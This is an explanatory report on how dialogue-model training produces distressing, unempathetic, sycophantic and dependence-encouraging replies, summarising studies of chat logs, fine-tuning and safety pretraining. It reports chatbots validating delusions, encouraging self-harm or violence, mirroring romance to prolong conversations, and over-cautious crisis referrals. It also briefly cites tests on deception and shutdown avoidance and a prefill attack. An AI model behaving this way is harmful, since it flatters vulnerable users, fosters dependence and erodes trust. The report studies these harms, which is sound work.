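# How training shapes emotionally harmful replies in dialogue systems

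## What counts as an emotionally harmful reply, and how are dialogue models trained?

A dialogue model is a language model trained to converse with people. ChatGPT, Claude and the companion app Replika run on such models. People ask them for recipes and code, and also tell them about bereavements, break-ups and thoughts of suicide. An emotionally harmful reply is one that distresses the user, fails to respond adequately to a feeling the user has expressed, or encourages the user to depend on the model. Factual errors and leaked data can also hurt people, but they raise different problems. This report examines how replies affect people's feelings and relationships, and how training can reward emotionally harmful replies or fail to penalise them.

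### Three kinds of harmful reply

A hypothetical example can show all three kinds. A nursing student writes to a dialogue model that she has failed her final exam for the second time and cannot face telling her parents.

A distressing reply is one that insults, threatens or frightens the user, or encourages self-harm. For example, the model might tell a user that she has wasted her parents' money and that they will be right to be ashamed of her.

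Suppose instead that it correctly gives the date of the next resit, the fee and the pass mark. That reply is unempathetic, meaning that it ignores, dismisses or misreads the feeling she expressed.

Or the model says that it is so sorry, that her parents have never understood her the way it does, and that she doesn't need to tell anyone else because it will always be there. This is a dependence-encouraging reply, which pushes the user to rely on the model instead of other people or her own judgement.

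The reply about her parents never understanding her is the warmest of the three, and someone who read it on its own might well like it best. The reply giving the resit dates is cold, but it contains nothing false or manipulative, and she may find it useful in the morning. Training a model to be warmer could therefore make its replies less cold but also encourage dependence. A filter for abusive language would block the insult but not the other two replies.

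Researchers had identified many of these harms before the current generation of assistants. In *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design*, Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) described conversational models that produce toxic text, agree with a user's offensive statements, or respond defensively or dismissively when corrected. They also imagined a companion chatbot for lonely people, and worried that it might displace human company and make its users less tolerant of other people's limited patience. Such harm may also come from programming rather than training. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes products whose programming makes the bot appear needy, so that users feel obliged to check on it every day.

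### Sycophancy, and when validation helps

Most research on how training produces bad replies to personal questions measures only sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Social sycophancy protects a user's self-image in personal matters, for example by validating conduct that others would criticise. If the nursing student adds that her examiner failed her out of spite, and the model agrees after hearing one side, the reply is sycophantic and may also harm her, say by setting her against a tutor who could have helped. But a model that gives way to a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia hurts nobody's feelings, and neither the insult nor the list of resit dates contains any flattery. Sycophancy can cause emotional harm, but measuring it is little help in judging how cold or cruel a model's replies are.

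The two overlap most in personal advice. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its Claude models and found sycophancy most often where people asked about relationships, according to the Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. Claude commonly agreed that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The same article describes a test in which researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon gave 11 models real scenarios from a popular Reddit forum and compared their answers with those of Reddit users. The models were nearly 50% more sycophantic than the Reddit users, though the size of the gap depends partly on the comparison group, since Reddit commenters may be blunter than a person's friends. Myra Cheng, who led the study, says one reason sycophancy is hard to remove is that a model cannot detect which parts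 of a prompt are wrong.

Besides agreeing with users, dialogue models draw them in by mirroring their way of speaking and building replies from what they said earlier, according to Marc Augustin, a psychiatrist quoted in the Hindustan Times. Both habits make the exchange feel like talking to someone, and a reply can do both without endorsing anything false.

Validation is difficult to classify because comfort and flattery can use nearly the same words. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They note that patients can benefit from talking about thoughts of suicide or of hurting others, and that it can help to acknowledge and understand the feelings behind those thoughts, but that indulging the fantasy itself may bring no benefit and may make matters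 worse. They also draw on cognitive models of psychosis, in which other people ordinarily test an overvalued idea against reality, and uncritical validation raises the risk that the idea will grow into a delusion.

A rough but workable rule, then, is to validate the feeling but be careful with any belief or plan attached to it. For example, "Of course you're dreading that call" validates the student's dread, while "You're right, he has it in for you" endorses a belief about a man the model knows nothing about. The rule will not settle every case, because the right response depends on the person's clinical circumstances, which Moore and colleagues suspect chatbots struggle to take into account.

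### Evidence from real conversations

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs containing 391,562 messages across 4,761 conversations. Some users sent in their own logs, and other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. The team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to the whole set, and checked a sample of 560 labels by hand.

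The press reported that chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. That figure is not a rate of harmful replies, because Moore and colleagues define sycophancy broadly, counting six behaviours. One of them, summarising what the user has just said to signal understanding, appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages, but human counsellors also do this on purpose. Another, attributing grand or historic significance to the user or the conversation, appeared in 37.5% and is much harder to defend.

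The more direct evidence of harm comes from far fewer messages. Two of the researchers read every message that the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and removed the false alarms, which left 69 about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings 66.2% of the time, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases (about seven). After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. (The last figure is 17% in one sentence of the March 2026 preprint, but 33.3% in the preprint's chart and in the summary of the published version.) Encouraging violence against others falls outside the three kinds of harmful reply, but it shows how far a chatbot can go along with a user.

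Two findings concern dependence. The chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. After either of them expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages.

The romantic replies may have kept people talking, but people already deep in a long conversation may also be the ones who turn romantic, and Moore and colleagues say that their findings are correlations. The study has no comparison group of users who came to no harm, and the team left out logs with no sign of delusion, so we can't tell from it how often ordinary users meet such replies. The software's labels are also noisy. Their agreement with the human majority was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.08 for the code covering chatbots that misrepresent their own abilities.

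The transcripts also can't show which part of a model's training produced a given behavior, because they record only conversations with the finished model. Most of the chats (81%) were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Clinicians' reports are broader and less specific. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* presents an American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 licensed US psychologists, conducted in April 2026. Some 36% said that their patients were developing a level of dependency on a chatbot, and 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% said that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. The Hindustan Times overstated the 68% figure by applying it to all the psychologists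 surveyed.

These are percentages of psychologists. A psychologist with one dependent patient counts the same as one with ten, so the 36% does not mean that a third of patients are dependent. Only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in chatbots or unusually worried by them. The survey is even weaker evidence about cause than the chat logs, because people in therapy already have troubles that may lead them to use a chatbot, and the psychologists did not observe what the chatbot wrote.

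### Attachment, dependence or addiction?

Researchers disagree about what to call the bonds that these psychologists describe, and each term has its own criteria. *AI in Psychotherapy* presents John Bowlby's 1969 definition of attachment, in which a person seeks closeness to someone, feels distress at separation, feels safe in their presence, and uses them as a secure base from which to explore. A Harvard article on Julian De Freitas's work makes the strong claim that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. It reports that Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. But closeness is only part of Bowlby's definition. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human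 Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users that comes nearer to the full definition. Users who thought better of the relationship also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. However, the survey recruited from social media groups for companion chatbots, which probably attract the most attached users.

Addiction is a stronger claim. In the viewpoint article *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use within a behavioural addiction framework, and suggest that it may interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. They do not test the framework. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" and compare it to the moral panics over earlier technologies. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*,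 a systematic review of companion AI research, finds that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on such systems as a clinical disorder.

Measurement is part of the problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales of "AI dependence" may confound emotional with functional dependence, so someone who cannot write an email without the model could score much like someone who cannot get through an evening without it. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* offers the most useful definition, reserving the word "dependence" for cases with impaired control or functional harm. Frequent or personally important use does not qualify by itself. By that standard, the psychologists' 36% is only a clinical impression.

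One can judge a reply without settling any of this. The message telling the student that her parents had never understood her encourages dependence, whether or not she becomes dependent.

### What each training stage scores

Developers train a dialogue model in stages. In each stage, the model receives text and produces either probabilities or a reply, which a formula or a judge then scores. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the score would be slightly better next time. A quality that the score doesn't measure can improve only as a side effect.

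Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it is scored on the probability it gave to the actual one. This is called maximum likelihood training because it adjusts the model to make the training text as probable as possible. If a forum user once jeered at a student for failing, the model improves its score by predicting the jeer, just as it does by predicting someone else's consolation. Bergman and colleagues noted that conversational models may learn toxic language from internet data in this way, and that even after the data is cleaned, models remain prone to toxic output in response to particular prompts. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave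 as an assistant.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on prompts paired with good replies that people have written or selected. They calculate the score as before, but usually count only the tokens of the reply. A kind and sensible answer to the nursing student becomes more probable if the examples contain similar answers. But the examples contain no replies labelled as bad, so SFT can't directly teach the model that an insult is worse than a list of resit dates. The model also tends to copy the habits of whoever wrote the examples, including answering grief with bullet points if that is what they did.

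In preference tuning, the model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater marks which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply raters will prefer. They then adjust the dialogue model so that its replies get a higher predicted reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Both methods use judgements of whole replies, so training can now favour a better reply over a harmful one.

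But a reply loses a comparison only if the rater dislikes it. Raters score single replies, as Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* observes, so they don't see effects that accumulate over a long relationship. The reply that promised the student it would always be there might easily win.

Later reinforcement learning works the same way but takes the score from a different source. For mathematics and programming, software can check whether the answer is right, but this check doesn't measure how the model treats a frightened person. Another model can grade conduct against written guidelines, so the result depends on what the guidelines cover and how well the grader applies them. Developers can also take the score from users, through a thumbs-up button (as OpenAI did in a 2025 update to GPT-4o) or through an engagement signal, which measures behaviour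 such as whether the user replies again or returns the next day. An engagement signal would count the student's return every night as a success even if she came back because she had stopped phoning her friends.

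## What does a model learn by imitating human conversation?

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share the maximum-likelihood score, which Khalatbari, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-Aware Gradient Descent for Safe Conversational AI*, write in its standard form. For a conversation $x$ and a reply $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

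where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the reply before token $t$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss smaller. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole reply's probability, so the loss is simply $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. It is zero if the model was certain of the reply that the person wrote, and it grows as the model makes that reply less probable.

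People answer the same message in different ways. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of people in the data who give the reply $y$ in the situation $x$. Averaged over all of them, the loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy, $H(p)$, measures how varied people's replies are, and training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the conditional distribution of the data, giving each reply as often as people gave it in that situation.

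Suppose three in ten replies to a student who has failed an exam are jeers. A model that imitates these replies perfectly will jeer with probability 0.3. The training objective has no term for the reply's effect on her. Her feelings can affect what the model learns only indirectly, because people usually have some idea of how their words will affect others and write accordingly.

### Agreement with offensive comments

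Early dialogue models learned mostly from Reddit. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured one habit these models picked up there, agreeing with offensive comments. The team collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half from forums with a reputation for toxicity, and selected them so that a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive in at least half of all the threads. DialoGPT, which had trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model, then each added a reply to every thread. Five crowd-workers read each thread and marked which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with the earlier ones. The resulting dataset is called ToxiChat.

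In ToxiChat, human replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time and with safe comments 13% of the time. Both models learned a weaker form of this pattern and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, compared with about three times as likely for people. The agreement labels are noisy, since the workers who assigned them scored 0.22 for consistency on a scale where 0 is chance. An automated analysis of 5 million threads found the same threefold difference, but it isn't fully independent evidence because its classifiers were trained on ToxiChat's labels.

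Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, leaving the replies to people who agree. If so, most of the disapproval is missing from the training data, because ignoring a comment leaves no text to imitate. A dialogue model normally has to answer every message, and its examples of how to answer an offensive one come mostly from people who agreed with it.

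The loss function makes it costly to behave better than the data. Suppose that people agree with offensive comments 42% of the time and a model agrees only 10% of the time. Even if it matches the data perfectly in every other respect, its extra loss is

$$0.42 \ln\frac{0.42}{0.10} + 0.58 \ln\frac{0.58}{0.90} \approx 0.60 - 0.25 = 0.35$$

nats per reply, a nat being the unit of loss with natural logarithms. Maximum-likelihood training would push this model's agreement rate back up towards 42%.

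Real models don't imitate people perfectly. On 500 threads ending in an offensive comment, an automatic classifier labeled 13.8% of DialoGPT's replies and 18.6% of GPT-3's as agreeing with the comment. It labeled 21.0% of Reddit users' replies as agreeing on a different set of 500 such threads.

Agreeing with a slur is closer to sycophancy than to a distressing reply, because it supports the person who wrote the slur and harms someone else. ToxiChat also contains evidence of plain hostility. The crowd-workers judged 389 of GPT-3's 2,000 replies offensive, and 179 of DialoGPT's. Reddit users attacked both individuals and groups, such as religious people and feminists, while the models' offensive replies were more often attacks on individuals. Baheti and colleagues also mention a test in which GPT-3 advised a hypothetical patient to commit suicide.

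ToxiChat does not measure replies that encourage dependence, but the same reasoning applies to them. When a user writes like someone in love, the likely continuation in human text is often a lover's reply. This would fit the romantic mirroring that Moore and colleagues found in chat logs, although the models in those logs had also been through every later stage of training.

### Unempathetic replies and the choice of corpus

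Reddit users also gave models poor examples of how to respond to someone who is upset. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) built a dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, to test whether better examples would help. They paid 810 crowd-workers in the United States to hold 24,850 short conversations. In each one, a worker chose an emotion, described a time they had felt it, and then told the story to a second worker, who responded without seeing the emotion's name or the written description. The conversations cover 32 emotions in roughly equal amounts.

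The researchers began with models trained to predict replies in 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. Some generated a reply word by word, while others retrieved one from a stock of existing replies. Crowd-workers rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. The main generative model scored 2.31 after training on Reddit alone and 3.25 after further training on EmpatheticDialogues. The main retrieval model's score rose from 2.82 to 3.76 after the same further training. The human listeners' replies scored 4.19.

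The retrieval model let Rashkin and colleagues check the cause without changing any of its parameters. When they replaced its stock of Reddit replies with kinder ones from EmpatheticDialogues, its score rose from 2.82 to 3.45, two-thirds of the total gain. A generative model with an added layer, trained only on Reddit, scored 2.8, lower than the smaller version after an hour of training on EmpatheticDialogues.

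One test message came from a parent whose son had failed his exams. A model that selected its responses from Reddit replies returned "Hopefully his mistakes can help you know what not to do on the tests." After fine-tuning, the model selected "Oh no! Did he not study?", which expresses sympathy but then suggests that the son may be to blame.

Raters also scored how relevant the replies were, and the generative model rose from 2.21 to 3.33, so some of its improvement in empathy may have come from replies that had more to do with the story. The test conversations also came from the same dataset as the training ones, which favours a model that has learned how those crowd-workers talk.

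Still, the result fits what public forums contain. Rashkin and colleagues cite research showing that people share their more intense and negative emotions through private channels. A collection of public web text is therefore likely to miss the conversations in which people comfort each other.

Fine-tuning made the retrieval models 2–3% less accurate at picking the real Reddit reply out of 100 candidates, a trade-off we would expect from the loss function. That drop is small, and so is the 0.35 nats in the worked example. The Reddit-trained generative model's average loss on EmpatheticDialogues was about 3.3 nats per token, so 0.35 nats is roughly a tenth of the average loss on a single token. The pressure to match people's conduct is weak in any one reply but recurs in every similar example.

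### Filtering and labelling the text

Rashkin and colleagues changed the training text but kept the loss function the same. In pretraining, the most common way to change the text is to remove the worst of it. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists website blocklists, keyword matching and hand-written rules among the most widely used filters, and warns that blocklists and keyword matching can accidentally discard a lot of text.

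DialoGPT's developers removed threads containing offensive phrases before training. In ToxiChat, only 3.35% of the model's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of Reddit users'. But DialoGPT still produced 179 offensive replies. The insult to the nursing student about her parents' money also contains no word that a blocklist would catch.

A trained classifier can catch more than a word list, but it makes its own errors. Bergman and colleagues note that such classifiers can learn to associate toxicity with mentions of particular identities or with African American English. A filter that uses such a classifier could remove harmless conversations among people in these groups, presumably including ones in which they support each other. Bergman and colleagues also point out that models trained on cleaned data may still respond inadequately when a user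 is abusive.

Recent practice hasn't moved far beyond this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, describes automated filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. None of the categories it names would cover a dismissive answer to a bereaved person.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on only good replies, or keep the bad ones and label them. Baheti and colleagues tried both methods on DialoGPT, using classifiers to label about 250,000 replies for each experiment. For the selection method, they fine-tuned the model only on replies that were inoffensive and took no side. Human judges then compared the models on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. The share of offensive replies fell from 26.0% to 18.4%, and agreement fell from 21.2%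 to 17.2%. The fall in agreement amounts to ten replies, which could easily be chance.

The labelling method puts a control code in front of each reply, a special token marking it as safe or offensive, and as neutral or agreeing. The model then learns $p(y \mid x, c)$, where $c$ is the code, and whoever runs it sets $c$ to "safe" and "neutral". This is meant to let the model learn from the bad replies without producing them, but the codes had little effect. The model agreed with the offensive comment 21.6% of the time, slightly more than before, and 22.8% of its replies were offensive. The paper's abstract attributes the falls of 19% and 29% to "controllable text generation", a term that covers both methods, but they came from selecting the replies.

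The same judges rated Blender, a Facebook chatbot fine-tuned on polite conversations meant to show personality, knowledge and empathy. Of the four models, it was the least offensive (13.6%) but also the most agreeable (26.0%), often opening with phrases like "I know right?" The politeness it learned carried over to its replies to bigots, an early sign of the trade-off in fine-tuning for warmth.

### Training against bad replies

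Ordinary maximum likelihood can use a bad reply only as something to imitate. Unlikelihood training also uses it as something to avoid. For a reply $y^-$ that someone has labelled as bad, it adds the term

$$L_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\sum_t \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

which grows as the model gives the bad tokens more probability.

Adding a loss term that penalizes bad replies helps more if those replies are also removed from the ordinary training data. In the earlier example, people agree with offensive comments 42% of the time. If each reply is treated as a single token and the agreeing replies count equally in the ordinary loss and the penalty, the total loss is lowest when the model agrees about 30% of the time. If they count only in the penalty, the total loss is lowest when the model never agrees.

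Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a bad token but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The lost probability goes to the other tokens, mostly to those that were already likely. If the next most likely continuation is a different insult, the probability of that insult rises.

The CRINGE loss deals with this by giving each bad token a rival. It samples an alternative from the model's own most probable predictions and trains the model to score it higher:

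$$L_{\mathrm{CRINGE}} = -\sum_t \log \frac{\exp(s^+_t)}{\exp(s^+_t) + \exp(s^-_t)}$$

Here $s^-_t$ is the model's raw score for the bad token, before conversion to a probability, and $s^+_t$ is its raw score for the alternative. The model can then write new replies, which developers label with a classifier and use for further training. Like preference tuning, the formula uses comparisons, but it compares single tokens instead of whole replies.

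Khalatbari and colleagues compared the unlikelihood and CRINGE losses with plain fine-tuning on clean replies, using a small version of Blender. They counted how often a model produced at least one toxic reply in five attempts. On a set of adversarial conversations where the training data included bad replies labelled as such, the rate was 34% with clean fine-tuning, 20% with unlikelihood and 18% with CRINGE. On ProsocialDialog, where users write objectionable things but every reply in the data is acceptable, neither loss did better than clean fine-tuning. The rates were 36% with clean fine-tuning, 40% with unlikelihood and 38% with CRINGE.

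Khalatbari and colleagues' own method scored 5% and 4%. It moves the model's predictions towards those of a clean model and away from those of a deliberately toxic one. The researchers had an interest in showing that their method worked, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

For emotional harm, labelling is the bigger obstacle. Khalatbari and colleagues define toxicity as profanity, threats, insults, harmful advice and similar content, which covers many distressing replies but not cold ones. "These are the resit dates" is a good answer to someone who asked for the dates, so labelling it as unempathetic requires judging it against what the user had just said.

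### Adding better examples during pretraining

Most of these repairs came after pretraining. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues moved control codes into pretraining itself, conditioning the model on scores of how well text matched human preferences. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report that this method produced less toxic models than fine-tuning did, at about 100 million parameters. They then tried a broader version of it on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

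Maini and colleagues scored the harmfulness of web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and used another language model to rewrite the harmful parts instead of deleting them. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst material into dialogues in which an assistant acknowledges a harmful request without judging the person, refuses it, and offers an alternative where possible. They also rewrote those dialogues as articles about why the conduct is wrong.

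The team tested whether the effects of pretraining lasted by giving each model ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning it on maths problems, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Afterwards, a model pretrained on the raw text complied with harmful requests 38.8% of the time. Adding the rewritten text reduced this to 33.6%, the refusals to 25.1% and the moral lessons to 20.0%. The figure fell to about 8% when the team also tagged unsafe passages during pretraining and had the model avoid continuations that were likely to lead to the tag. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left it at about 30%, so this kind of label seems to work better when introduced early.

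A model answering as an AI assistant can also draw on what people have written about AI assistants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters and several thousand scenarios, each offering an acceptable choice and a tempting bad one. A base model trained on ordinary web text made the bad choice 45% of the time. Filtering out text about AI reduced the rate to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. On scenarios for which the team had written no documents, adding the synthetic documents reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

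The difference remained after Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a prompt also told the models to behave well, the model trained with the added documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

The scenarios cover topics such as deception, seeking power, avoiding shutdown and sycophancy, so they don't show how a model would treat someone in tears. The result suggests testing this by adding documents in which an assistant listens well to an upset person and encourages them to call a friend.

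### Does filtering leave a model unable to recognise cruelty or distress?

If a filter removes all the cruelty from the training text, the model may never learn what cruelty looks like. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts up to 25% of the data.

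The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it distinguished toxic statements from harmless ones. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations also separated the two more accurately. This agrees with an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues, cited by Li, Chen and colleagues, that filtering toxic text out of the training data weakens a model's ability to identify toxicity.

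The models also wrote more toxic text, as expected from maximum likelihood training. But most attempts at detoxification then worked better on them than on the clean models. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts about minority groups and disabled people.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
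| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering of internal activations | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which is further imitation, left only a small gap between the two models. The gap was much larger with DPO and with steering, probably because these methods push the model away from something and can do so more precisely if the model represents that thing clearly. The benefit of steering began to shrink when the share of 4chan text rose much above 10%.

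Maini and colleagues similarly found that training only on the text scored safest raised compliance with harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), from much the same team, compared models trained only on safe text with models for which the rewritten text and refusals were introduced at different points. With ordinary text generation, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe, and the safest were those given the new material after 20% or 60% of training. However, the safe-only models were also trained without the refusals, so they may have been less safe because they had no examples of good answers to harmful requests. The comparison by Maini and colleagues is cleaner on this point, since neither of its two models was trained on the refusals.

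Filtering can also fail by leaving the model able to work out what was removed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that went from a harm to a drug that causes it, but kept statements that went from a drug to its harmful side effects. After safety training, the model refused direct requests for a way to hurt someone. But when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, it gave the harmful information 31% of the time, apparently by reversing the statements it had read.

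Removing all mention of harmful effects largely stopped the attack, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 54%. Li, Tang and colleagues had more success by keeping those mentions and adding a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each passage of the training text. The attack then worked 8% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions was 75%.

So the objection looks sound for cruel text, at least in models of this size, which are far smaller than commercial assistants. It doesn't hold for every kind of text, since filtering out text about AI made Tice and colleagues' models behave better.

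The evidence about distress is only indirect, because none of these experiments tested whether a model could recognise suffering in a user's message, and abuse on 4chan is a poor substitute for a message from someone who has just lost a parent. Filtering might still do damage. A filter that blocked every page mentioning suicide would remove forum threads in which strangers support someone in crisis, along with pages that encourage suicide. EmpatheticDialogues shows that models respond better after training on conversations in which people describe painful feelings and receive decent replies. Testing whether removing such conversations does harm would require repeating the 4chan experiment with support forums, varying how much of that text each model is trained on and then checking whether it recognises that a user is in trouble.

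## What changes when a model is fine-tuned to be warm or to play a companion?

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but the developer picks the replies and so can choose the character that the model imitates. One way is to have another model rewrite existing replies in a new tone. The loss doesn't separate tone from content, because it counts every token equally, whether the token is part of a factual claim or of "I'm so sorry you're going through this". The model also has to generalise from these examples to messages that the developer never included.

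### Warmer replies and more errors

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier tone makes a model less accurate. They used 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, which contained 3,667 replies. The sample had equal numbers of factual, creative, technical and advice conversations, along with refusals and a mixed category.

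GPT-4o then rewrote every reply, under instructions to write like "someone's closest and most supportive friend" (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025 preprint). It had to validate feelings, use "we" and suggest an ongoing rapport, but leave every fact unchanged. So the character in these examples was kind and also claimed a close friendship with the user.

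The researchers fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies ("B" means billion parameters). To measure a reply's warmth, they used an older model, GPT-2, to compare the reply's probability after phrases like "My friend said" with its probability after phrases like "The stranger said". The scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the data, and human raters also found the new replies warmer.

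This measure captures intimacy better than empathy. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared it with people's ratings of pairs of replies. The measure agreed with people about which reply was more empathetic in 31% of pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them in 80%.

Ibrahim and colleagues then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They repeated the questions with an added personal remark, a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), or both. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was.

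| What the user wrote | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotional remark | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Across the four tasks, the average increase in error rate on plain questions ranged from 4.9 percentage points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine, below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

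Warm models made 11 points more errors when the user expressed a false belief, but only about 4 of those points reflect extra sycophancy. The rest are ordinary mistakes, because warm models also made about 7 points more errors when the user expressed no belief.

The gap widened by a similar amount when users expressed sadness. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and then agrees.

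Emotional remarks don't affect every model in this way. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to existing test questions, and most of the models they tested became slightly less likely to agree with the user. But medical reasoning got worse. Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes answered an upset person's medical question by referring them to crisis services. Someone asking about a drug would probably find that reply unempathetic, however cautious it was.

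These tests mostly measure factual accuracy, so they measure emotional harm only indirectly. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that, when giving personal advice, warm models also affirm users more in cases where they shouldn't, which is closer to emotional harm. They did not test whether the warm models encouraged dependence.

### What the control models rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the tone it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Compared with the original models, the cold models had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The cold models had lower error rates than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

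For these three models, the result rules out the choice of conversations and further training alone as explanations. It also makes it unlikely that GPT-4o introduced errors into the warm replies. According to the preprint, the team made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most factual errors would have remained. The comparison is weakest for GPT-4o, whose cold version was trained at a lower learning rate and may have changed less.

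The researchers also checked other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on school mathematics and broad knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on the original replies, and they made no cold version of Llama 8B or Mistral-Small. Shi and colleagues did train on original replies, using three models of about 8 billion parameters and 15,870 conversations from the same source. Across tests of general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, the models' scores fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations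 and the tests, rather than from warmth.

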